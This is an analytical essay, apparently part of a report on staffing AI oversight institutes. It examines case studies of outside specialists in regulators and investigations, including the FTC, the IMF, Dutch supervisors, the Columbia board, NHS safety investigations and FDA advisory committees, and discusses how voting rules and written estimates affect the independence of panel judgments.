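The economists had their own bureau and wore what they called "two hats". They helped the lawyers build cases, and they separately advised the commissioners on whether to bring them. By the mid-1960s they could formally support or oppose action against a merger. Pitofsky explains in *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy* that the separate advice mattered because staff in a bureaucracy tend to settle their disagreements before they send a proposal upwards, and play down arguments that were important earlier on. Economists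 who challenged the lawyers openly forced them to think their proposals through and let the commissioners see the points in dispute.

Pitofsky, then an FTC commissioner, reviewed Robert Katzmann's 1980 book on how the agency chose its cases. Until the late 1960s, the FTC mostly responded to letters of complaint, many forwarded by members of Congress. Most of its competition cases used the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against price discrimination that Congress passed to protect small firms from larger rivals.

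| Period | Share of the FTC's competition cases brought under the Robinson-Patman Act |
|---|---|
| 1960–1964 | 89% |
| 1965–1969 | 57% |
| 1975–1979 | 6% |

The economists doubted that such cases did any good, and eventually produced evidence that enforcing the act mainly harmed the small firms it was supposed to help. If the agency had to sue, they preferred "structural" cases, meant to change an industry that a few companies dominate, to cases about one company's conduct. Katzmann found that economists had gained far more say over which cases to bring, often opposed the traditional ones, and reinforced the move towards structural cases.

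The timing makes it hard to credit the separate bureau alone for the change in the agency's cases. The economists had been back in one bureau since 1961, yet price-discrimination cases still made up more than half of the caseload in the late 1960s. They became rare only after severe public criticism had brought the agency new leaders, a much larger budget and new lawyers. Of the 170 lawyers in the competition bureau in 1975, only 20 had been there before 1970. Having their own bureau let the economists disagree, but the agency's choice of cases changed most when its leaders wanted it to.

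The lawyers also kept much of their power. They controlled most of the information about each case, and in the late 1990s some managers on the consumer protection side kept economists out of meetings with the companies under investigation. *Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright* (2015) calls the economics bureau's role as an independent analyst one of the most critical features of the FTC's structure, but opens with the remark that in bureaucratic disputes "the larger group usually wins".

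Pautler reports that Eisner (1991) thought economists would have more influence if they were not in a separate organisation, a view Pautler finds odd given what happened between 1955 and 1961. The two may mean different things by influence, since an economist on a lawyer's team can affect how the team writes its complaint, while one in another bureau can tell the commissioners to reject it. Interviewers for a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) asked agencies how the way they organise their economists affects the objectivity of the analysis and, as a separate question, its influence on decisions.

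### When the second profession's view becomes the common one

Economics eventually influenced thinking across the whole agency. Pautler cites several observers who regard the rise of economics as a major reason why the FTC changed after the 1960s. In 2007 Michael Salinger, director of the FTC's Bureau of Economics, told a meeting of senior staff that the bureau was the reason the FTC regulated more flexibly than the Food and Drug Administration. He was serious, although the audience laughed.

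An AI institute that recruited outsiders might hope for this kind of success, but it has a drawback. When lawyers and commissioners reason as economists do, the economists' advice surprises them less often, and a mistake common among economists is more likely to go unchallenged. Pitofsky thought that the fall in Robinson-Patman cases to 6% was probably an over-reaction. The structural cases that replaced them included a 1973 suit against the major oil companies. The FTC spent 12–14% of its annual antitrust budget on that suit for most of a decade and had still not got beyond the early stages of gathering evidence. Pitofsky judged the results of the decade's litigation modest, though he thought it too early to judge the most ambitious cases.

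The economists' outlook had changed too. In 1918, after investigating the five largest meat-packing companies, the FTC recommended that the government own the stockyards and refrigerated rail cars, and its economic division's reports on other industries also seem to have favoured public control. By the 1970s the FTC's economists tended to trust free markets, so the views a second profession brings to a regulator can change over time.

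### One profession at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies and lends to countries in difficulty, is staffed largely by economists. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined the IMF's monitoring between 2004 and 2007, when it should have been warning governments about the coming crash. The evaluators blamed its failure to do so on a high degree of groupthink, in which members of a group stop testing the beliefs they share, and on "intellectual capture", in which overseers adopt the ideas of those they oversee. They also blamed incomplete methods of analysis and a general belief that a major crisis in large rich economies was unlikely.

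The IMF's models focused on traditional macroeconomics and did not capture the risks building up inside the American and British financial systems. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the IMF urged governments to deal with growing imbalances between countries, but its tone stayed optimistic even after the crisis had begun.

In their formal reply (IMF, 2011), the staff said that their reports on Britain and the United States had mentioned many of the weaknesses that later mattered, but had misjudged how important they were to the system as a whole. If so, a specialist who only pointed out those weaknesses would have added little. The staff needed someone who would have taken the weaknesses more seriously and kept saying that they were serious.

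Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011) objected that the problem was the economics, not groupthink. The post is polemical, but the distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. If some economists had doubts and kept quiet, the IMF could have learnt of those doubts by protecting or rewarding dissent. If they had all been trained to think a crash was unlikely, they had no doubts to report, and the IMF would have needed people with different training, such as bank supervisors or traders.

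A second evaluation, published in June 2011, covered the IMF's research. Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) reports that this evaluation echoed the first, and that academics and national officials thought the research reached predetermined conclusions. The two reports came out only five months apart, too soon for new recruits to have changed the staff's outlook, so the second is better evidence of how widespread the problem was than of whether any remedy worked.

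### Dutch supervisors who came from the industry

Financial supervisors have the opposite problem from the FTC's economists. They need people who understand banks, and those people have often worked in one. In *I just cannot get you out of my head* (2014), Veltrop and de Haan, researchers at the Dutch central bank, studied whether such recruits remain loyal to the industry. About half of Dutch supervisors had come from the financial industry.

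Veltrop and de Haan sent an anonymous survey to all the financial supervisors at the central bank, which checks that banks, insurers and pension funds are sound, and at the authority that polices their conduct. They analysed 254 responses. They measured how strongly respondents identified with the financial sector by asking, for example, whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult. They also measured how strongly respondents identified with being a supervisor, and had them rate their own performance as they thought their boss would.

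Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, though the correlation was only 0.17. Those who identified with it more rated their performance lower, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of identification, after controlling for factors such as their identification with the profession. The link was strong only among people who identified weakly with the supervisory profession. The implied slope is about −0.37 for someone one standard deviation below average on professional identity and about −0.03 for someone one standard deviation above. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that institutions should strengthen supervisors' professional identity through courses and professional groups, since they can't sensibly cut off contact with the industry.

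The study's performance questions cover whether people complete their duties adequately, not whether they are too lenient with banks, so they measure something narrower than its argument. The average score was 6.06 out of 7, which leaves little room to tell good supervisors from mediocre ones. The unadjusted correlation between identifying with the sector and performance was only −0.05 and not statistically significant. Adjusting for professional identity alone takes it to about −0.16, because people who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which went with higher ratings. That may be the right adjustment, but the finding of a negative relationship depends on it. The total effect that Veltrop and de Haan trace from industry experience through identification is also small, since roughly six extra years in the industry lowered performance by about 0.03 standard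 deviations.

The survey contains a hint that supervisors are socialised into the industry they oversee. Veltrop and de Haan write that time as a supervisor doesn't affect identification with the industry, but in their regression identification rises slightly with years in the job, with a statistically significant coefficient of 0.14. Contact with banks may gradually win supervisors over, or people who like the industry may stay longer in a job that deals with it. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Someone who came to an AI institute from nuclear power and spent five years visiting the same three laboratories could also come to identify with the industry, without ever having worked for a laboratory.

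The Dutch supervisors shared the professional identity that seemed to protect them. A shared identity may help a panel resist the companies it oversees, but it may also make its members more alike.

### Judges on a two-week course

Few officials are better protected from pressure than American federal judges, who serve for life. From 1976 to 1998, the legal scholar Henry Manne's institute ran a two-week economics course for them, funded by businesses and conservative foundations. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the institute paid for a beachside hotel. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including appointees of both Republican and Democratic presidents.

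Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated the course's effect on judges' decisions, using about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences. They compared how a judge's decisions changed after the course with the decisions of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign cases roughly at random, so trained judges did not receive different kinds of cases. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted applicants in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck.

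| Judges' behaviour | Estimated change after the course | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations | The difference fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by about 16 percentage points | In some versions, votes were already moving this way before the course |
| Sending a convicted defendant to prison | Up by about 6 percentage points | Other trends before the course may have contributed |
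| Length of sentence | Up by about 20% | Sensitive to the method of analysis |

Ash and colleagues can't fully rule out that some judges attended because their views were already changing, and some of the results for appeal courts disappear when each case counts equally instead of each judge's year. Their estimates of the increase in conservative votes in labour and regulation cases range widely, and the most cautious is 5 percentage points from a starting rate of 46%. Even that would mean that two weeks of teaching changed about 9% of the votes that would not otherwise have been conservative (0.05/0.54), which is a large effect for so short a course.

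The judges seem to have learnt concepts more than tools. Their opinions used more of the language of costs, incentives and efficiency, but no more of the language of statistics, and perhaps less. Similarly, an outsider who takes a short course in machine learning from the specialists on her panel could learn what an evaluation is and why her colleagues consider some of them reliable, but still be unable to rerun one to check its reliability herself.

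A course can influence its students through what it leaves out. Both liberal and conservative economists were invited to teach Manne's course, but George Priest, a regular instructor, observed that the liberals mostly taught topics on which their politics made little difference. The changes in sentencing also fit the lecturers' interests. Friedman used to open his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs, and the rise in prison sentences was smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes, though it was clear for other crimes. If insiders design an AI institute's training, they may teach every method accurately and still pass on their sense of which risks deserve attention.

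Training can also improve judgment. Ash and colleagues cite Baye and Wright (2011), who found that judges with economics training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed. An aviation specialist who knows no machine learning may defer to her colleagues because she can't follow their arguments. If she learns it all from them, she has a better chance of noticing a mistake, but she may still agree with them because she understands the arguments as they do. Her chances would be better still if she also learnt from people who disagree with them.

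The evidence that judges pick up ideas from one another is weaker. A 2017 draft of *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu) claimed that judges who served with trained colleagues began to use more economic language. The later version finds little evidence of such spillovers. A short, organised course apparently changed judges more than their colleagues did, even though appeal judges sit together for years.

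### A unit, a reporting line and standards of their own

The FTC's economists lost their separate unit and reporting line in 1955, and their training alone gave them little influence. After 1961 they had both back, and in time they opposed cases the lawyers wanted. The IMF's evaluation office also has its own reporting line, independent of the IMF's management and at arm's length from its executive board. That position allowed it to publish harsh criticism of the staff, although by then the crash had made their mistake obvious.

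Standards seem to have mattered more in the Netherlands, where the former industry employees had no separate unit. Among those who thought of themselves primarily as supervisors, loyalty to the industry had almost no link to poorer performance. But the judges, who had life tenure and a demanding profession, were more independent than any of these groups, and they still voted differently after one course. A separate reporting line protects an overseer who already disagrees with the people she checks, but it can't make her disagree if she learnt the subject from them.

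These cases differ in too many other ways to show that structure was decisive. Only the FTC changed its structure and then changed it back, and nobody recorded how often its economists disagreed with its lawyers before, during and after.

None of the studies measured correlated errors either. The FTC's economists and lawyers often disagreed, but a disagreement shows that at least one side was wrong, not which one. The Dutch survey collected ratings of people rather than those people's judgments of the same banks. The judges' votes moved in one direction, but a uniform shift doesn't by itself make errors less correlated, and courts have no agreed answer key for identifying wrong votes. At the IMF, many economists were wrong about the same event, but a single event can't show how often they would be wrong together.

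The FTC's merger files could come closest to measuring how independent the two professions' judgments are. Economists and lawyers there have made separate recommendations about the same mergers, and researchers can check whether prices rose after the ones that went ahead. Pautler writes that the agency avoided such reviews for years, partly for fear of finding that it had been wrong, but has since begun to do them. Someone with access to both the recommendations and the price reviews could count how often the two professions made the same mistake on a merger. The count would leave out mergers that the agency blocked. It would also understate how differently the two groups might think, since they usually worked from the same evidence, most of which reached the economists through the lawyers.

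## What happened when safety specialists moved into another industry's oversight?

The FTC's lawyers and economists worked in the same agency for decades, so their history offers little evidence about a recruit from another industry. Space flight, healthcare and road safety have each taken on a specialist from outside, and all three specialists have described what happened.

### A sociologist on the Columbia investigation

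On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during the return. After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA had drawn up a plan that assigned the investigation of any such accident to the holders of seven posts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), four of these officials ran safety or accident investigation offices in the Air Force, the Navy and the Transportation Department. NASA appointed a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, as chairman, and five more members joined over the next few weeks.

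The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had safety specialists from another industry, and they brought its habits with them. One was Steven Wallace, who ran accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration. In Aerospace America's *Steven Wallace, Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, he recalls bringing in three of his own investigators. One of those investigators led the interview with Linda Ham, the manager who had turned down engineers' requests for satellite pictures of the damaged wing.

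At first the Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for the physical cause. Wallace says it did not yet realise that it might have to examine NASA's culture. A member of the board's staff recalls in The Space Review's *The Gehman Board* that most of the staff came from the military, engineering and the hard sciences. They followed several leads that turned out to have nothing to do with the accident. The board also expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, because NASA had promised reforms after Challenger, but its members concluded that NASA's description of its safety culture did not match reality.

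Several people turned the investigation towards NASA itself. A young staff member urged Gehman in February to involve social scientists, and Congress pressed him to look at management and budgets. Wallace thinks Gehman had wanted to find the root cause from the first day. About two weeks after the accident, Gehman read a book about Challenger by Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Boston College.

Vaughan's book explains how careful people come to accept a danger. Challenger's booster rockets had rubber seals (O-rings) that hot gas was never supposed to damage. When it did, engineers analysed the damage and decided that the design could tolerate it, and the flights continued. That decision set a precedent, and each flight that returned safely with damaged seals then counted as evidence that such damage was acceptable. Over time, engineers accepted more of it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation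 of deviance. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate Challenger, compared those launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, because someone playing Russian roulette knows the risk, whereas NASA's engineers believed their own analysis. She reached this view by reconstructing what people knew when they made each decision, instead of working backwards from the explosion.

The foam had a similar history. The shuttle's original design did not allow for foam strikes, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought foam might have come off on every flight. In October 2002, two launches before Columbia's last, a large piece hit one of the booster rockets. Managers classified this incident as less serious than earlier ones.

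### How the theory reached the report

In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recounts going to Houston in April 2003 to testify. She expected hostile questions but found that the members studying NASA's decisions had already applied her ideas to the foam. They began sending her drafts, and she joined the staff at the end of June.

The Air Force officers who wrote the drafts relied on psychological theories about individuals, which they attributed to the military's belief in leadership. Vaughan argued that the organisation's structure and culture explained the evidence better. The outline ranked the organisational causes by importance, but she proposed giving them equal weight and showing how each led to the next. Gehman agreed, except about the chapter on NASA's past. "History is a scene setter, not a cause," he told her. She offered to write a trial chapter, which traced how budget decisions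 by the White House and Congress had changed NASA, and how those changes affected engineers' judgments about O-rings and foam.

Gehman accepted it. The published chapter includes the lines "History is not just a backdrop or a scene-setter. History is cause." NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) confirms that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter. Thirteen readers spent four hours going through a draft line by line. Vaughan says they shortened it and softened its style but kept all her main points.

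Vaughan thought the chapter on NASA's safety system turned out less well. In the last weeks, while she and the general in charge of the chapter were away, another board member reorganised it, and the final version dropped the causal link between NASA's organisation and its weak safety system. She noticed that the sociological argument drifted whenever she was absent.

Some criticism of NASA's management was likely even without Vaughan, because Congress, the chairman and the aviation investigators were all looking for causes beyond the foam. But without her, it might have focused more on individual leaders, and would probably have given less weight to decisions that politicians had made years earlier.

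### Was the board a second opinion?

The board studied a second accident and reached the same conclusion as Vaughan, but not independently. The chairman had read her book within weeks, copies had circulated among the staff, and she wrote one of the report's chapters. If her theory was wrong about NASA, the board could easily have been wrong in the same way.

The board did make some attempts to check its explanation. The members studying the foam decisions also looked at other technical problems from the same years, and found that NASA had halted launches to fix them. This made for a stronger test, because their theory had to explain those halts as well as the foam decisions. They also recorded differences between the accidents. Before Challenger, engineers had written a series of increasingly worried documents about the seals, but investigators found no similar series about the foam.

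In April Vaughan told the board that she had seen no evidence that schedule pressure had affected decisions in the Columbia case, as it had with Challenger. In July a field investigator sent a detailed report showing that it had. The board was therefore still collecting evidence that could change her mind. But the new evidence also made the second accident look more like the first, and investigators who know an earlier case may search harder for missing similarities than for differences.

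Vaughan admits that she gave up her critical distance during a summer of twelve-hour days at the board (CAIB), hanging up her hat "as a critical sociologist at the CAIB door". She attributes this to belonging to the group and sharing its goals, not to the salary. The agency officials in the previous section took on their colleagues' assumptions over years, but Vaughan's account suggests that an intense project can have a similar effect in two months.

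After Vaughan published her book in 1996, many organisations asked for her advice, but NASA did not. On the day the board published its report, she told CNN (2003) that NASA needed to pay attention to outsiders. NASA then invited her to speak to its senior managers, two of whom asked whether the answer was to hire engineers with different personalities. She suggested placing sociologists and anthropologists inside the agency and replacing them each year so that they would not absorb its culture. The manager of the International Space Station liked the idea and planned a study, but he dropped it in February 2004, after NASA headquarters had commissioned its own study of the agency's culture and wanted the first results within six months.

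Vaughan's expertise was the same in every setting, but on the board she had access to the evidence, a draft to write and a chairman, Gehman, who wanted her analysis. The board also had enough public authority to make NASA respond. Gehman had moved the deadline from 1 July to 26 August, which gave her time to write her chapter. Once the board dissolved, she says, she lost her power base.

She is an imperfect model for an AI institute's recruits in one respect, because she already knew NASA when she arrived. She had spent nine years studying how it made decisions about the same vehicle. It would be hard to find an outsider to engineering who knows an AI laboratory that well.

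### An air accident investigator in the health service

England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened in April 2017 to investigate harm to patients in the National Health Service. Its first chief investigator, Keith Conradi, had run Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, and the new branch adopted many of the aviation branch's methods. Its reports did not assign blame or liability. Its investigators promised to protect what staff told them, so that a nurse could explain a mistake without supplying evidence for a disciplinary case. The branch addressed many of its recommendations to national bodies that could change equipment or procedures everywhere, not just to the hospital where the harm occurred.

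Conradi could not bring the rest of aviation's system with him. Until October 2023 no Act of Parliament protected the evidence, and the branch was not independent of the NHS. It could recommend changes but not enforce them. Air accident investigators can't enforce theirs either, but they can usually count on a regulator and airlines to take their reports seriously.

On his last day in office, in July 2022, Conradi wrote to the Health Secretary that successive leaders of NHS England, which runs the service, had shown "little interest" in the branch's work. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Serious concerns raised about senior NHS leaders’ approach to patient safety* (2022), he also complained that NHS England had not participated properly in several investigations delayed by the pandemic, and that this had reduced the reports' effect on safety. In *Letter from Keith Conradi, Chief Investigator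 at HSIB* (2022), he called for a regulated safety management system, like those that airlines must have. Such a system requires an organisation to look for hazards continually, act on them, and make particular people responsible for doing so. His request suggests that five years in the job had convinced him that good investigations achieve little if nobody has a duty to act on them.

The branch also had serious internal problems. NHS England commissioned the King's Fund, a health charity, to review the branch's leadership and culture before it became independent. Patient Safety Learning's *Bullying, sexism and racism ‘prevalent and tolerated’ at national regulator* relays a report by the trade journal HSJ that the reviewers had found bullying, sexism and racism that went "right to the top of the organisation". Whistleblowers separately told the journal of poor governance, confused decisions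 and long delays to reports, according to HSJ's *Safety watchdog hit by poor governance and culture*. NHS England was not a neutral client, since Conradi accused its leaders of neglecting his work, but the King's Fund was a separate organisation. The branch's methods for studying failures in other workplaces don't appear to have prevented these problems in its own.

None of this shows whether the investigations made patients safer. *Mind the implementation gap* (2022), by the charity Patient Safety Learning, comes closest to assessing their effect. It lists the branch's reports among six areas in which the health service knows how to improve safety but doesn't do it. The other five include public inquiries and coroners' reports, whose authors did not come from aviation, so the inaction can't be a reaction to aviation's methods alone. The health ombudsman, PHSO, blamed politicians for creating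 a confusing set of safety organisations, often in response to a crisis, and named the branch as one of them.

The scale of healthcare also made the method harder to transfer. Aviation investigators can examine every major crash, but the NHS has about 600 million patient contacts a year, and only about 3,000 of them lead to a safety investigation, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape*. Whoever chooses those 3,000 largely decides which dangers the NHS learns about. AI incidents may present the same difficulty, since a popular model can have more conversations in a few days than the NHS has patients in a year.

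In October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which has legal independence and legal protection for its evidence, replaced the branch. The branch's maternity investigations went to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The new body may soon move there too. Penny Dash's review, published by the Department of Health and Social Care in July 2025, recommended that it remain a centre of excellence but operate as an independent branch within the Commission, according to the consultancy Carnall Farrar (2025). The government accepted all nine of Dash's recommendations, NHS Providers reports.

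This would undo the separation of investigator and regulator that aviation relies on, and hospital staff may be reluctant to confide in people who work for the same organisation as inspectors. The law could still keep the evidence separate, and a larger organisation might get more hospitals to act on the recommendations. Conradi gave healthcare a method it had lacked, and his successors still use it. By his own account, though, the national leaders who could have acted on the results mostly sidelined them.

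### A human-factors specialist at the road safety regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, appointed Missy Cummings as a senior adviser in October 2021. She had been one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and was then a professor at Duke University, where she studied how people work with automated machines. She had also publicly criticised Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but relies on the driver to watch the road.

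Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called Cummings's record "extremely biased against Tesla", and Tesla supporters petitioned against her appointment. Critics also pointed to her seat on the board of Veoneer, which made car sensors. She recused herself from matters involving Tesla, so the agency could not use her on the company whose driver-assistance system she had studied and criticised most.

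The financial objection was reasonable, because a director of a company that sells sensors has an interest in which sensors regulators favour, and leaving the board doesn't remove every suspicion. The objection to her published views is harder to accept as a general rule. An outsider's record of disagreeing with an industry is some of the best evidence that her judgment differs from the industry's, but it is also the easiest thing to quote as evidence of her bias. If AI institutes excluded everyone who had criticised a leading laboratory, they would be left with outsiders who agreed with the laboratories or had never written about them.

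NHTSA's tough actions on Autopilot are poor evidence of her influence. The agency opened its main investigation in August 2021, two months before her appointment, and expanded it in June 2022, while she was recused. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after she had left. Her colleagues seem to have been able to reach an unwelcome conclusion about Tesla without her. She may have influenced how they thought about other companies or about automated driving in general, but an adviser's influence on colleagues rarely leaves public evidence.

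In a 2023 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Cummings called the lack of technical comprehension across industry and government "appalling". She said in particular that people did not understand how much the AI in cars has in common with large language models, since both rely on statistical guesses. Hiring more people from aviation would not fix that lack of AI knowledge. Cummings could contest a company's engineering claims, but few of her colleagues could follow the argument. She isn't a neutral judge of the agency, which had to keep her away from its most prominent cases, but the problem she describes would limit any lone specialist.

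### The recruits nobody wrote about

All three cases are well known because something dramatic happened. Vaughan's ideas ended up in a famous report, Conradi wrote an angry letter, and Musk attacked Cummings in public. Nobody would have had a reason to write about a recruit who joined a regulator, learnt its ways and signed the same conclusions as everyone else.

Published accounts can give a misleading picture of how often safety specialists make a difference in another industry's oversight. Suppose 100 specialists make the move. Ten change an important conclusion, and the other 90 fit in. If half of the ten leave a published account but only one in a hundred of the others does, a researcher will find about six accounts, five of which describe success. She might conclude that more than 80% of such recruits make a difference when the true figure is 10%. She could make the opposite mistake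 if failures were published more often than successes, since an outsider who quietly improves a hundred decisions may be as unlikely to leave a published account as one who improves none.

After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's safety from outside, though most of the panel's full-time support staff were NASA employees. In November 1996 the panel reviewed a contract that would hand much of the shuttle's operation to a private company, and concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later another team warned that cost-cutting was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. The panel may have been right about what it could see in 1996, since the contract's effects took years to appear. Its conclusion is in the Columbia report only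 because the shuttle crashed, and few people would otherwise have had a reason to look it up.

Vaughan says her own profession, sociology, also lacks a cumulative record of what has and hasn't worked when its members advise on policy, and why. A record for recruits from other safety fields would have to start from a list of everyone appointed, including those with no visible influence. The Columbia board's report lists its staff in an appendix, so a researcher could still find the other outsiders who worked there and ask what, if anything, they changed.

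## How can an oversight body keep its recruits' judgments independent?

With a full list of recruits, an institute could see which of them had changed nothing, but only after they had served. Before they arrive, it can choose the rules they will judge under. Researchers have studied several such rules, on real committees or in experiments.

### Voting in turn or all at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts about the medicines it finds hardest to judge. A committee usually has 11 standing members, and the FDA adds temporary members who know the disease or the drug. After a day of presentations and discussion, the members vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to sell. The agency can ignore the vote but usually follows it.

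Until the end of July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in turn, often explaining themselves as they went. Since then they have voted at the same time, at first mostly by raising hands and later with electronic buttons, and explained their votes afterwards. The FDA said it made the change because early votes might influence later ones.

That can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a drug is as likely to be good as bad, and each member's own reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time. The first two members rely on their own readings and vote yes. The third reads the evidence as a no, but two yes readings against one no make the drug four times as likely to be good as bad, so she does well to defer to them and vote yes. Her vote then adds no information, and a fourth member who hears three yeses has heard only two independent opinions. Voting in turn makes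 this kind of deference easy.

Committees may also agree because a case is clear, so unanimity doesn't prove that anyone followed anyone else. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, separated the two explanations using 10,466 votes from 1996 to 2014. They used votes cast all at once to measure how much members agree when nobody can see a colleague's vote, then looked for extra agreement among votes cast in turn. They estimated that about half the members took earlier votes into account, and that this led members to vote against their own reading in about 9% of the votes cast in turn. In their simulation of an evenly balanced case, committees that voted in turn were unanimous 25% of the time, compared with 9% for committees that voted all at once.

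Newham and Midjord estimate that temporary members were the most likely to take account of earlier votes, at 55%, compared with 38% of regular members. An outsider who joins an AI panel for a single decision is in the same position as a temporary member. Patient representatives, most of whom presumably had less scientific training than the doctors around them, were the least influenced, at 32%, though that estimate is imprecise. They also had less accurate information than regular members, so their independence does not show that they judged better. In the simulations, voting in turn did particularly badly when members had poor information, which is probably normal for a panel judging a new AI system.

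Urfalino and Costa's *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (2010) found a weaker effect when it compared 38 votes from before the change with 83 from after it. Unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The share of votes with a majority of at least three quarters, including unanimous votes, hardly moved (69% before, 71% after). Urfalino and Costa think that most of the agreement was genuine, because the evidence often pointed one way, and that a few undecided or timid members went along with the majority.

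Urfalino and Costa describe the principle behind the reform as sharing reasons but not verdicts. They argue that ending voting aloud mattered as much as ending voting in turn, because members who spoke their votes could attach conditions to them. In February 2005 an FDA committee voted 17–15 to let the painkiller Vioxx return to the market after its maker had withdrawn it. Four of the 17 had said yes only with restrictions, such as a lower dose. They had answered a different question from the one the FDA asked, and without them the vote was 13–15. An AI oversight board would often face the same problem, because "yes, if the company first fixes its monitor" is a vote against approving the system as it stands.

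*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a larger study by Chan and Markou of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, suggests that the new rule also changed the discussion. Unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences in the drugs, the questions and the committees' membership. Discussions covered more ground after the change, as measured by how widely the words spoken ranged in meaning. Members put more of their questions to one another, and the quieter ones spoke more. Chan and Markou's explanation is that members who must vote at the same time can't wait to hear other people's votes, so they have to find out what their colleagues know before voting.

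They attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to the broader discussions. That share is less certain than the fall itself, because a contentious drug would produce both a broader discussion and a split vote. They also followed the drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| What happened to the drug later | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted all at once |
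|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received its first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Had an existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

These figures are encouraging because the committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change and 67% before it, so they had not simply become stricter. But newer drugs had had less time for problems to appear, and when Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. Every committee changed its rule on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest, and in 2007 Congress gave it stronger powers over drug safety, so better committees may be only part of the reason fewer drugs had problems.

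Hiding votes doesn't remove the effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined split votes on one heart-device panel between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when the panel voted all at once. If they had been following the others, they should have been in the majority more often. But the study left out unanimous votes, where followers would mostly be found. An AI oversight body could reasonably draw lots for speaking order as well as hide the votes.

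Discussion can still be useful. Canen and Iaryczower estimated in *Innovation Adoption by Committee* that deliberation significantly increased the accuracy of FDA committees, and that changing the rules of deliberation or the membership did not uniformly improve results. Simultaneous voting takes almost no effort and leaves the discussion in place, so it is the easiest of these choices to recommend. Publishing the count, as Australia's central bank now does, is a separate decision.

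### Written estimates before the discussion

If panel members discuss a question before writing down their views, the panel has no record of what each of them thought at the start. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by having each expert answer a questionnaire alone. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with the reasons for them, and the experts revise their own. The process repeats until the answers stop changing much.

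*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest first estimate was about a hundred times the lowest, but by the last round it was only about twice the lowest. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment shows that the Delphi method produces agreement, not accuracy. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Gene Rowe and George Wright, 1999) reviews later experiments that measured accuracy. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of people who never interacted, and in two they were less accurate. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one.

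Seeing other people's answers can also do harm. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures, several times. Some of them saw the others' estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and their confidence grew, but the average did not become more accurate. A board watching them might have taken the growing agreement and confidence as evidence that the estimates were right.

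Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), a study with 1,360 participants. When each participant saw the same number of other people's answers, the average answer became more accurate, because people with poor estimates tended to revise more than people with good ones. When one person's answer was visible to everyone, the group moved towards it, whether or not it was right. On an AI panel, that person is likely to be the most respected machine-learning researcher.

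An AI oversight body can benefit from discussion and still preserve its members' first answers if it collects them in writing, circulates them without names, lets members revise them, and keeps both versions. The chair could then see whether the outsiders had moved towards the insiders' average, as in the nine-member example, and ask what had persuaded them. A good reason, such as a fact they had not known, would justify the move, but if they had moved because they thought the insiders knew more, the chair would have reason to give weight to their first estimates.

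### What only one member knows

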